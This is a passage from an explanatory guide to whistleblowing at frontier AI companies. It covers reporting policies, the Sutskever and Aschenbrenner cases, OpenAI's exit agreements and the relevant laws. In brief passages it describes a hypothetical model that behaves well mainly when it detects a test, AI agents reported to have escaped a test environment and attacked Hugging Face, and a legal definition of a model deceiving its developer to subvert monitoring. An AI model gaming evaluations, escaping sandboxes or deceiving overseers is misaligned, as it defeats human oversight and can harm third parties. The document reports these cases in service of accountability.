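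| Meta | People its unpublished policy covers; full marks for breadth | Planned for AI risks; no credit for two-way contact | Planned for AI risks: a governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk | No credit for a separate channel for reports about executives | Promised in its code of conduct |
| xAI | Its own employees | No credit | A designated person; xAI says investigations are independent | No credit for a separate channel for reports about executives | xAI says it forbids retaliation; the policy is private |

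The institute's overall scores out of 10 were 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI, 4.7 for Meta and 1.0 for xAI. The differences among the first three mean very little. Google scored as well as companies that published their policies because the institute accepted its survey answers, which outsiders cannot check against a published policy. Meta's score rose from 2.2 in Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), possibly only because Meta has become more forthcoming. Its answers did not appear in Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), but it answered in 2026.

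Some individual scores also look doubtful. The institute gave OpenAI no points for two-way anonymous contact, although OpenAI promises it in its policy. It gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about executives, but AIWI found no such process in the policy. AIWI seems right, because under the policy the company may notify the Audit Committee or escalate a safety concern to the board's safety committee, but employees have no direct route to either.

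At Anthropic, concerns that go above the scaling officer go to the president, Daniela Amodei. She is a director, so a report about the scaling officer reaches the board. But she is also the chief executive's sister, which makes it awkward to bring her a complaint that involves him.

### Misconduct and safety concerns at OpenAI

OpenAI sorts reports into two kinds and handles them very differently. One kind is misconduct, which includes intentional violations of its AI safety policies. An investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether someone broke a rule. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally promises an update within 30 days.

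At OpenAI, a safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could cause harm, for example because of gaps in testing or weak safeguards. Compliance staff and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can escalate the concern or conclude that the right people have already decided it. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the person who raised the concern when the review ends but sets no deadline, although California law requires monthly updates on some reports of catastrophic danger.

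This is a reasonable way to handle a disagreement of judgement, because an investigator can't establish whether a company should wait six months before a release. It works less well for a broken commitment. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its published rules on dangerous capabilities, as an example of a safety concern. Breaking the framework on purpose also counts as misconduct. An insider with evidence of intent should say so, because that may determine whether anyone investigates.

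### How much protection a policy gives

OpenAI's 2026 policy was an improvement. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised the company for running its reporting channels through its legal team, the same team that would defend it against a whistleblower. Under the new policy, compliance coordinates the reviews. AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations.

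But AIWI warned that internal policies don't create enforceable rights unless they explicitly say so and the employment contract doesn't take those rights away. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", so a company can dismiss them for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid. The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* (2018) that the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the SEC's whistleblower programme, doesn't protect someone from retaliation if they report a securities violation only internally.

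AIWI cites a figure that makes internal reporting look especially dangerous: 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. Since most people report internally first, most victims of retaliation would be internal reporters even if every route were equally risky. If 75% of all whistleblowers start internally, the rate of retaliation against them compared with the rest is

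(0.95 / 0.75) / (0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 6.3.

Even this corrected figure is unreliable, because the 75% describes only the people who won awards for their reports. Employers also rarely retaliate against someone who went quietly to a regulator, because they don't know who it was. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how much danger an internal report adds, though they are still a good reason to get advice before reporting.

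### Sutskever's memorandum

In 2023, Ilya Sutskever had about as much access to OpenAI's board as an insider can have. He was the company's chief scientist and one of its six directors, and his report led the board to dismiss the chief executive, who was reinstated five days later.

Sutskever testified about the episode on 1 October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit. He said he wrote a 52-page memorandum at the request of OpenAI's independent directors. It opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it to Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley in a self-deleting email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He had waited to act until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

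On 17 November 2023 those three directors and Sutskever removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave the public and the staff almost no details. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, but more than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employee shares depended on the company surviving. That weekend the board also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which Sutskever said he opposed.

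Sutskever signed the employees' letter on 20 November and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. The next day the company agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but they could not run the company without its staff and Microsoft.

Sutskever told Musk's lawyers that the process was rushed and that the directors lacked experience. His evidence was also weaker than its length suggests, because much of it came from Mira Murati, then the technology chief, and he had not checked some of her claims with the people they were about. He said he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters. Murati's testimony at the 2026 trial supported his general complaint about Altman's honesty, but the directors did not have that testimony in 2023.

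The memorandum was mainly about how Altman treated colleagues and the board, though it is sometimes remembered as a warning about dangerous AI. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. OpenAI's new board commissioned the review, so it isn't fully independent, but the memorandum's opening charges are consistent with the review's finding. The loss of trust still matters for safety, because a board will have trouble overseeing safety if it can't trust the chief executive's reports.

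### Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, co-led by Sutskever, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", arguing that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Later that year he shared it with some board members, after an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV in November 2026. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024.

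Two months later, Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the company's leaders were angry that he had gone to the board, and that human resources gave him a formal warning for it. The stated reason for his dismissal was a leak. He had sent three outside researchers a document about future safety measures for comment, which he said was normal practice, and he thought he had removed everything sensitive. OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He said the company told him that the security memo was why it had dismissed him instead of warning him again.

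OpenAI denied that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had led to his departure. It said in 2024 that it had dealt with the breach and told the board about it before he joined. Aschenbrenner said that a major incident happened after he wrote the memo, so he and OpenAI either disagree about the timing or mean different incidents. OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker saw only Slack channels (internal chat groups) that were open to the whole company.

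Both accounts of the dismissal could be partly true. OpenAI may have had a real rule against sharing the document and enforced it more harshly because he had gone to the board. The best evidence would be how the company treated other employees who shared similar documents externally, but it has not published that information. Without it, outsiders have little basis for treating the case as either proven retaliation or an ordinary leak.

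He also had fewer formal options than an employee has now. OpenAI introduced its anonymous line only in April 2024, according to its earlier web page *Raising concerns policy*. An anonymous report might have protected him, but colleagues can recognize the writer of a long memo if they have heard him make the same distinctive argument.

### Years of warnings about security

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff besides Aschenbrenner had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Employees took these concerns to top executives and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with rivals than about security.

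They complained that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Three of them said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the sandboxes (closed-off test environments) where researchers stress-test new models. Another complaint was that employees often changed these tools without anyone testing the changes for weaknesses.

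OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in defence against insiders, criminals and governments. She said its recent actions showed the security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". OpenAI also said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. The shared repository does not contain model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The company said it now regularly reviews its internal tools, which is consistent with the claim that it previously did not.

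The sources are anonymous, and some may have grievances. But outside events support two of their complaints. In July 2026 researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the shared repository. The same month OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. In October an engineer was arrested, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. His arrest is weaker support, since strict limits on access to code would not have kept him out of the room.

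The New York Times reported a more direct warning about the tests, in an article that The Straits Times republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). According to the article, two employees emailed top executives to raise the alarm months before the escape, and the executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

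These warnings may have been less obvious at the time than they look in hindsight. Staff at a large company warn about many things, and reporters mostly hear about the warnings that came true. A dated record of every warning, the reply and the outcome would show whether executives had ignored an unusually good warning. If OpenAI has such a record, nobody outside the company has seen it.

OpenAI responded later. In August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, one of Reuters' sources said. In November, after Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced another security drive. The company would work with the security firm Cathedral Systems and pay up to $172,000 for exceptional findings, according to the announcement quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

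### How many people stay quiet

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey that Movchan Agency published on its own blog. In it, 82% of AI workers said they had at some point stayed quiet in an internal meeting about "a safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because speaking felt professionally risky. The figure circulated in October 2026 as the share of AI workers who stay silent about safety, but the question was broader than that. It would count someone who once let an exaggerated sales claim pass as well as someone who hid a dangerous test result.

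The 82% also depends on whom the agency counted as an AI worker. The term could cover researchers at Anthropic or marketers at a firm that sells chatbots, and Mousicos' figure does not separate them. Applying it to the five frontier developers would require evidence that the survey sampled their staff. The figure includes anyone who has ever stayed silent, even once, and 54% said they had done so more than once.

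The reasons respondents gave are more useful: 42% feared an industry blacklist and 40% feared losing equity. AIWI heard similar worries from current and former insiders at frontier companies. Many did not know or understand their company's reporting system, and some suspected that using it would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One feared "subtle, indirect consequences" more than dismissal. Another said that managers automatically learned who had attended whistleblowing training. AIWI drew on interviews and anonymous comments and did not state its sample, so this evidence cannot show how common the fear is, but it does concern frontier companies.

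A hotline may therefore receive few reports because the company has few problems or because staff are afraid to report them. The company could find out which by surveying staff anonymously and tracking how many people who file reports leave within a year. AIWI asks companies to publish such figures, but none of the five had done so when it rated them.

### Signs that the channel has failed

An insider who has lost an argument may feel that nobody listened. OpenAI asks its staff to consider whether a decision they dislike was made in good faith, on sound reasoning and after real debate. That is a fair test, though the company benefits if staff answer yes. If Norhaven's executives read the policy analyst's case for a six-month delay, answer her main points and still release the model, the channel has worked, even if their decision turns out to be wrong.

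Other outcomes are much harder to excuse:

- The agreed date passes, and nobody can say who is handling the report or when they will finish.
- The person whose decision is in question also decides what happens to the complaint.
- The reply avoids the facts. The product manager asks about 4 and 18 March and hears that safety is Norhaven's highest priority.
- Managers admit the problem and promise to fix it, and then the next model goes on sale before its tests.
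- The company looks for the author of an anonymous report, or a named reporter suddenly loses duties, access or invitations to meetings.
- Someone deletes relevant records or tells staff to stop writing things down.

One missed date may only mean that someone was on holiday, so a second request to a different recipient is usually sensible. The last two signs justify seeking outside legal advice at once, because an insider who waits may lose both the evidence and the job. Imminent danger can also justify going further before the channel has had time to fail. If the Norhaven researcher learns on Thursday that the model will get control of the company's servers on Friday, a promise to reply within 30 days won't help him.

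## Checking what a contract lets an insider say

The Norhaven researcher has had no useful answer from his managers and is thinking of going outside the company. Before he talks to anyone, he should find every document he has signed since he joined. In 2024, OpenAI's staff discovered that one line in the documents they signed when they joined could cost them millions.

### Reading the papers

A new employee normally signs an employment contract and a confidentiality agreement, and either may contain a non-disparagement clause. An employee who receives equity accepts a grant agreement and the company's share plan, which is often a separate document that few people read. When he leaves, the company may offer him a separation agreement, often in return for severance pay. He can refuse to sign that one, but he needs to know what he would lose. In each paper he should check:

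- What counts as confidential. "Trade secrets" is fairly narrow, while "all non-public information" covers almost everything he knows about the company.
- How long each promise lasts. A ban on criticism with no end date lasts for life.
- The exceptions. A well-drafted agreement lets him report to regulators and make any other disclosure the law protects.
- Whether he may tell anyone that the agreement exists.
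- What the company can do if he breaks it. It might sue, demand a fixed sum for each breach, take him to private arbitration or cancel his shares.
- Any promise to sign something later, because he can't yet know what will be in it.

### What each term does

A confidentiality agreement covers facts the company keeps private. If the researcher reveals that Norhaven's unreleased model behaves well mainly when it detects a test, he breaks the agreement even if he praises the company for finding out. A non-disparagement clause covers criticism, even when it reveals nothing private. If he calls Norhaven careless based on its published safety report, he breaks the clause.

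Companies have good reasons for confidentiality. An insider who published a security weakness could help a thief. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) adds that an employee may misjudge a risk or not know the whole context. The case for banning criticism is much weaker, because defamation law already covers damaging falsehoods.

A company can threaten to take away an employee's vested equity if he breaks these promises or refuses to make them. If the company sues him, it must prove a breach, and the judge may find the clause void. If it cancels his shares instead, he has to sue to get them back. The threat doesn't work against someone like Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before any of his equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

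Together, the terms can silence a person almost completely. Under them he can't share his evidence or criticize the company, and he may be afraid to test either restriction because he could lose his equity. If the agreement is also secret, other people may mistake his silence for approval. In a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong, started by the user simeon_c, one participant defended confidentiality agreements as normal. He had signed OpenAI's about three times, once just to give a talk there. But he thought that signing a secret non-disparagement agreement should probably disqualify people from jobs in which others might read their silence about a company as a good sign.

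### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI had used its exit terms since 2019. Employees received much of their pay as units that gave them a share of the company's profits. The papers they signed on joining required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their units, including vested ones. A general release is usually a waiver of legal claims, so even a careful reader would have expected to give up only the right to sue. The release OpenAI gave people when they left also banned them for life from criticising the company.

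Kelsey Piper of Vox made this public on 17 May 2024. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, she wrote that people leaving the company would break the agreement just by acknowledging that it existed. People who signed therefore could not warn those who left after them, which helps explain how the practice lasted five years.

Five days later, Piper's second Vox report (2024) published the papers themselves. In two cases she reviewed, the offer expired after seven days. When one departing employee asked for another week to get legal advice, a company representative insisted on the deadline. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". When a former employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI made a different threat, writing that he could not take part in future share sales arranged by the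 company unless he signed. The units were then almost impossible to sell any other way, so OpenAI could keep him from his money and still truthfully say that it had not cancelled any of them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 without signing. He wrote on LessWrong that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. If it was worth nearly $2 million, as Sayidali and colleagues later wrote, the rest of the family's net worth was roughly $350,000. He wanted to keep the right to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say or whether the sacrifice was worth it. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he kept his right to criticise the company but could not publish confidential information.

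Sam Altman apologised on 18 May, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, then the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had noticed the problem about a month earlier. But OpenAI was still sending out papers with the old terms on 29 April, and Altman had signed the holding company's documents in April 2023. Those documents let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", and choose who could join a share sale.

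Altman's signature makes him responsible for those terms but doesn't prove he had read them. Some former colleagues don't believe his denial. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former employees asked in April 2025 to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit. One of them, Todor Markov, told the court in a declaration that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a rival, but he had been at OpenAI when Altman gave his explanation.

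The company reversed its policy within a week of Piper's first report. It promised never to cancel vested equity, even for people who had refused to sign, such as Kokotajlo. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from old ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". That exception probably matters most for senior people, who have the bargaining power to demand that the company not criticise them either.

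OpenAI was vaguer about share sales. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, but did not say whether they could sell without signing. That December, OpenAI let some former staff join a sale to SoftBank at $210 a share, according to Goldman (2024). Even so, a company that chooses who can sell can still exclude a critic.

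### A right to warn

Kokotajlo helped to organise the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
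- It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It will let them raise such concerns publicly too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would largely decide for himself when the other processes had failed. But without it, a company could ignore a report indefinitely and still punish the employee for going public.

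The letter disappointed readers who expected dramatic revelations. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, and Microsoft denied it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that the whistleblowers' agreements with OpenAI might explain the lack of detail. That is plausible, but people with nothing more to reveal would also have given few details, so the letter is better evidence about the contracts than about the models.

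In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up SEC whistleblower awards, and that the non-disparagement terms had no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures. The SEC does not appear to have brought a public case over the agreements, so the allegations remain untested.

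### Anthropic's statement

The same month, LessWrong users scrutinised Anthropic's own agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that the company had never tied vested equity to a promise not to criticise it. But he acknowledged that it had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had been removing these terms since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

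This practice was much milder than OpenAI's, because nobody stood to lose shares they had already earned. Still, McCandlish's promise covered safety concerns but not, for example, a complaint about how a manager had treated someone. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also committed that any non-disparagement clause in future agreements would let people raise safety concerns and disclose that the clause existed.

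### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's staff in Britain found the ban in documents they had signed while still employed. Many had to accept it to get the job, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*.

On 21 October 2026 the BBC published an interview with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had resigned over Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries. She criticised Google in the interview, although she said that in principle she could not do so for the rest of her life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month over the military work, posted a clause on X the same day from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that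 the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and had no exception for protected disclosures. He said he had complained about it in a formal protected disclosure in September, but nothing had changed.

Current staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same wording. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". Two spoke anonymously to the Washington Post, and one argued that speaking out is often the only way the public learns about the harms of AI, NDTV reported.

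Google responded on 30 October, when an executive told staff internally that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires, removing the part of the clause that applies after employment ends. New hires still may not disparage Google while they work there. Older contracts still contain the lifetime clause, and staff who signed them have only the executive's promise that Google will not enforce it.

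An English court would probably not let Google sue a former employee who had relied on that promise when speaking out. But Google could probably withdraw the promise for the future, and an employee may not want to risk her savings on an internal message from an executive who might later leave. Staff therefore want Google to amend the existing contracts. The simplest way to do this would be a signed deed, which under English law can release someone from an obligation without payment in return.

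Google also told the BBC that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. These channels and policies may help current employees but would not help Liguori, who had already left and wanted to speak to the public.

### The companies' terms at the end of 2026

The table is based on company announcements and staff disclosures. An insider's own signed agreements may have different terms, especially if they are old or were individually negotiated.

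| Company | Criticism after leaving | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Standard exit papers no longer forbid it; most old clauses released in 2024 | A mutual clause; conditions for joining share sales |
| Anthropic | Standard terms under removal since June 2024; no enforcement over safety concerns | An old severance agreement or non-US contract, if the criticism isn't about safety |
| Google DeepMind | Allowed under new UK contracts; forbidden under some older ones, with a promise not to enforce | Whether Google has put a release in writing |
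| Meta | No published standard terms | Any severance agreement |
| xAI | No published standard terms | All papers, including those from before SpaceX bought the company |

### What the law voids

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would stop a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several failures, such as a crime or a danger to health and safety. The protection also depends on whom the worker tells.

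A DeepMind engineer could therefore report a qualifying danger to the right authority even though her contract has no exception for it. Section 43J would not protect her if she said on a podcast that Google's leaders were greedy, because that is an opinion. Liguori's statement that she felt ashamed to work at Google is also an opinion, so the section probably would not cover it. It could cover evidence that a military contract broke the law.

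In the United States, the SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Sayidali and colleagues explain that a company can break the rule by imposing a silencing agreement, even if nobody stays silent as a result. They note that the SEC brought a record number of these cases in its 2024 financial year, including one with an $18 million penalty. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing employees to give up whistleblower awards. But the rule protects only contact with the SEC, and a company can have a dangerous model without breaching securities law.

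California restricts these agreements more broadly. An employer may not use a non-disparagement clause to stop employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, or forbid them from reporting suspected lawbreaking to the government. SB 53 bars contracts that prevent certain employees from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. An employer offering a separation agreement must tell the departing employee that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline may have met that minimum, since seven calendar days usually include five business days. California does not forbid a company from paying a departing employee to stay silent about lawful but reckless conduct.

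The SEC's approach discourages silencing clauses better than section 43J does, because an American company that leaves such a clause in its documents risks a fine. Under section 43J, a British employer that writes too broad a clause loses only the void part and pays no penalty, so its lawyers have little reason to take the clause out.

### Why a void clause still works

In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that sweeping confidentiality agreements deter reports even when courts would not enforce them, because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. One DeepMind employee doubted that Google could enforce the lifetime clause and concluded it must be there "to basically intimidate people". Google may have copied the clause from an old template, but a reader of the contract can't tell, and the clause has much the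 same effect either way.

Even an insider who knows the law has to work out which public statements their contract restricts, because a clause that is void for a report to a regulator may be valid for an interview. One participant in the LessWrong discussion had met many people who dealt with this uncertainty by sharing almost nothing about their former employer, though their agreements allowed them to say much more.

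Companies sometimes enforce these clauses. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir in March 2025. Meta took her to arbitration under a non-disparagement clause in her 2017 severance agreement, and the arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. A British member of parliament later said that she faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The order did not silence her entirely, since the publisher kept selling the book and she testified before a US Senate subcommittee that April, but few engineers would want to go through the same thing to publish an essay.

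### Weighing $2 million against speaking

Norhaven's policy analyst, who wanted a six-month delay, now resigns. She has $2 million in vested equity and about $350,000 in other savings, roughly the same split as Kokotajlo had. Norhaven asks her to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and warns that she may lose the equity if she refuses. Her lawyer thinks the threat is probably unlawful and estimates a 5% chance that Norhaven carries it out and wins. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out legal fees.

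If she signs and keeps quiet, she keeps the $2 million. If she refuses and speaks, her average loss is 5% of $2 million, or $100,000. That understates what the risk means to her, because losing 85% of everything she owns would change her life. Economists often assume that people care about proportional changes in their wealth. On that assumption, a probability *p* of being left with 15% of her wealth *W* is as bad as a certain loss of

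*W*(1 − 0.15^*p*).

With *W* at $2.35 million and *p* at 5%, this comes to about $213,000.

| Chance of losing the equity | Average loss | Equivalent certain loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | $44,000 |
| 5% | $100,000 | $213,000 |
| 20% | $400,000 | $743,000 |
| 100% | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

She should refuse if the freedom to criticise Norhaven is worth more than $213,000 to her, which depends on what she has to say. Her confidentiality agreement still covers the test results, so refusing would let her publish her opinion and little else. If several former colleagues already make the same case in public, signing may be reasonable. Even if she signed, she could still make any report that the law protects.

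Signing and then criticising Norhaven is usually the worst choice, because the company would have a signed promise to enforce. She could instead ask for changes before she signs, such as an exception for safety concerns or a one-year limit.

Norhaven might threaten to keep her out of its share sales instead of cancelling her equity. If that delayed her sale by three years, and she wanted a 15% annual return for waiting, the delay would cost her about $685,000 even though she kept all her shares. This threat would be much weaker once Norhaven listed its shares.

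The estimate of *p* matters most in the calculation, and she is badly placed to make it alone. If the true chance is 1% but the wording of the agreement frightens her into thinking it is 20%, the threat will seem about 17 times as costly as it should. A lawyer who corrected that mistake would remove about $700,000 of imagined cost, probably for a small fraction of that in fees.

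## Reporting a danger to a public authority

The Norhaven researcher has read his contracts and is thinking of telling a public authority about the model that behaves well mainly when it detects a test. He has evidence of a danger but not of a crime. Whether the law protects him depends on where he works, whom he tells and, in California, what his job is.

American lawmakers have usually protected whistleblowers one industry at a time. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. Those industries had detailed safety or conduct rules, so an engineer who reported a dangerous reactor could usually name the rule it broke. Few such rules exist for AI, so a law that protects only reports of illegality does little for someone who reports a new kind of danger.

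Lawmakers can close this gap by protecting people who warn of danger even when nobody has broken a rule, or by requiring companies to manage the danger, so that neglecting it becomes illegal. California has done some of both.

### California

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its whistleblower provisions apply to frontier developers, defined as those that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They protect only "covered employees", meaning employees, not contractors, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher probably qualifies if testing models is part of his job. The product manager who discovered the missed outside tests has a weaker case, although handling the testers' contract may be enough.

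A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

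This standard is hard to meet. An OpenAI employee who had predicted exactly what happened at Hugging Face would have been describing a cyberattack without human oversight, but probably not one that would cause $1 billion in damage. To be protected, the employee would have needed good reason to expect something much worse.

The other ground for a report is that the company has broken SB 53's own rules. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must follow the safety framework it publishes. The law also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. So a covered employee who knows that a chief executive's reassurance is false may be able to report the reassurance itself.

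The researcher may also have a breach to report. Under SB 53, it is a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Norhaven must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the model's behaviour meets that definition and Norhaven doesn't report it in time, Norhaven has breached its reporting duty, even though the danger itself broke no rule.

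The researcher can tell California's attorney general, who runs a whistleblower hotline, or a federal authority. He can also tell a manager with authority over him, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. These recipients do not include the Office of Emergency Services. An employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to that office can still rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, but one who reports only a danger cannot. That section protects employees in any job who report lawbreaking to a government agency.

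Norhaven must tell covered employees about these rights. If it is a large developer, it must also run an anonymous internal channel, give each person who reports a concern monthly updates, and share reports and its responses every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

If Norhaven punishes the researcher, he can sue, ask for a temporary court order while the case continues, and recover his lawyers' fees if he wins. He only has to show that his report contributed to the punishment. Norhaven must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished him even without the report.

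A recent dispute shows how much these provisions leave out. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even if OpenAI dismissed her for raising these concerns, harm to children from a consumer product would rarely meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. She would have a better claim under the general law if she had reasonable cause to believe the launch was illegal.

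### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and appears to contain no whistleblower protection of its own. Employees there have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which suits AI better than most older statutes do. It protects workers, including former employees and individual contractors, who reasonably believe that the employer's conduct breaks a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger.

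Before going to a public body, a New York worker must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer. The law makes exceptions, for example when the danger is imminent and serious or when the worker reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence. A worker who wins a retaliation claim can get the job back with lost pay, and punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful.

Illinois offers similar protection under its general Whistleblower Act, which since January 2025 has covered good-faith reports to government of a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. This protection is separate from any that the state's frontier AI law gives employees.

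### The federal bill

An employee of an AI company can already use federal securities law if the company has misled investors. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report a securities violation to the SEC, including staff of private companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report shareholder fraud, even if they report it only internally. Neither law helps the researcher unless Norhaven's statements to investors conflict with what he has found.

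The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties, would protect him more directly. The House version is H.R. 3460. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors who report either of two things:

- An "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.
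- An "AI violation", meaning a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to" a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

A person who reports a danger needs only a reasonable belief that it exists. They can report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or any member of Congress. Inside the company, they can tell a supervisor or someone else "working for the employer" who has authority to deal with the problem.

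Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about Chinese espionage at OpenAI described the kind of weakness the first category covers. But he took it to board members, and a court would have to decide whether an outside director "works for" the company. The bill would not have protected him for sending a document to three outside researchers.

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided the case within 180 days, the employee could ask a federal court for a jury trial. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages that include legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

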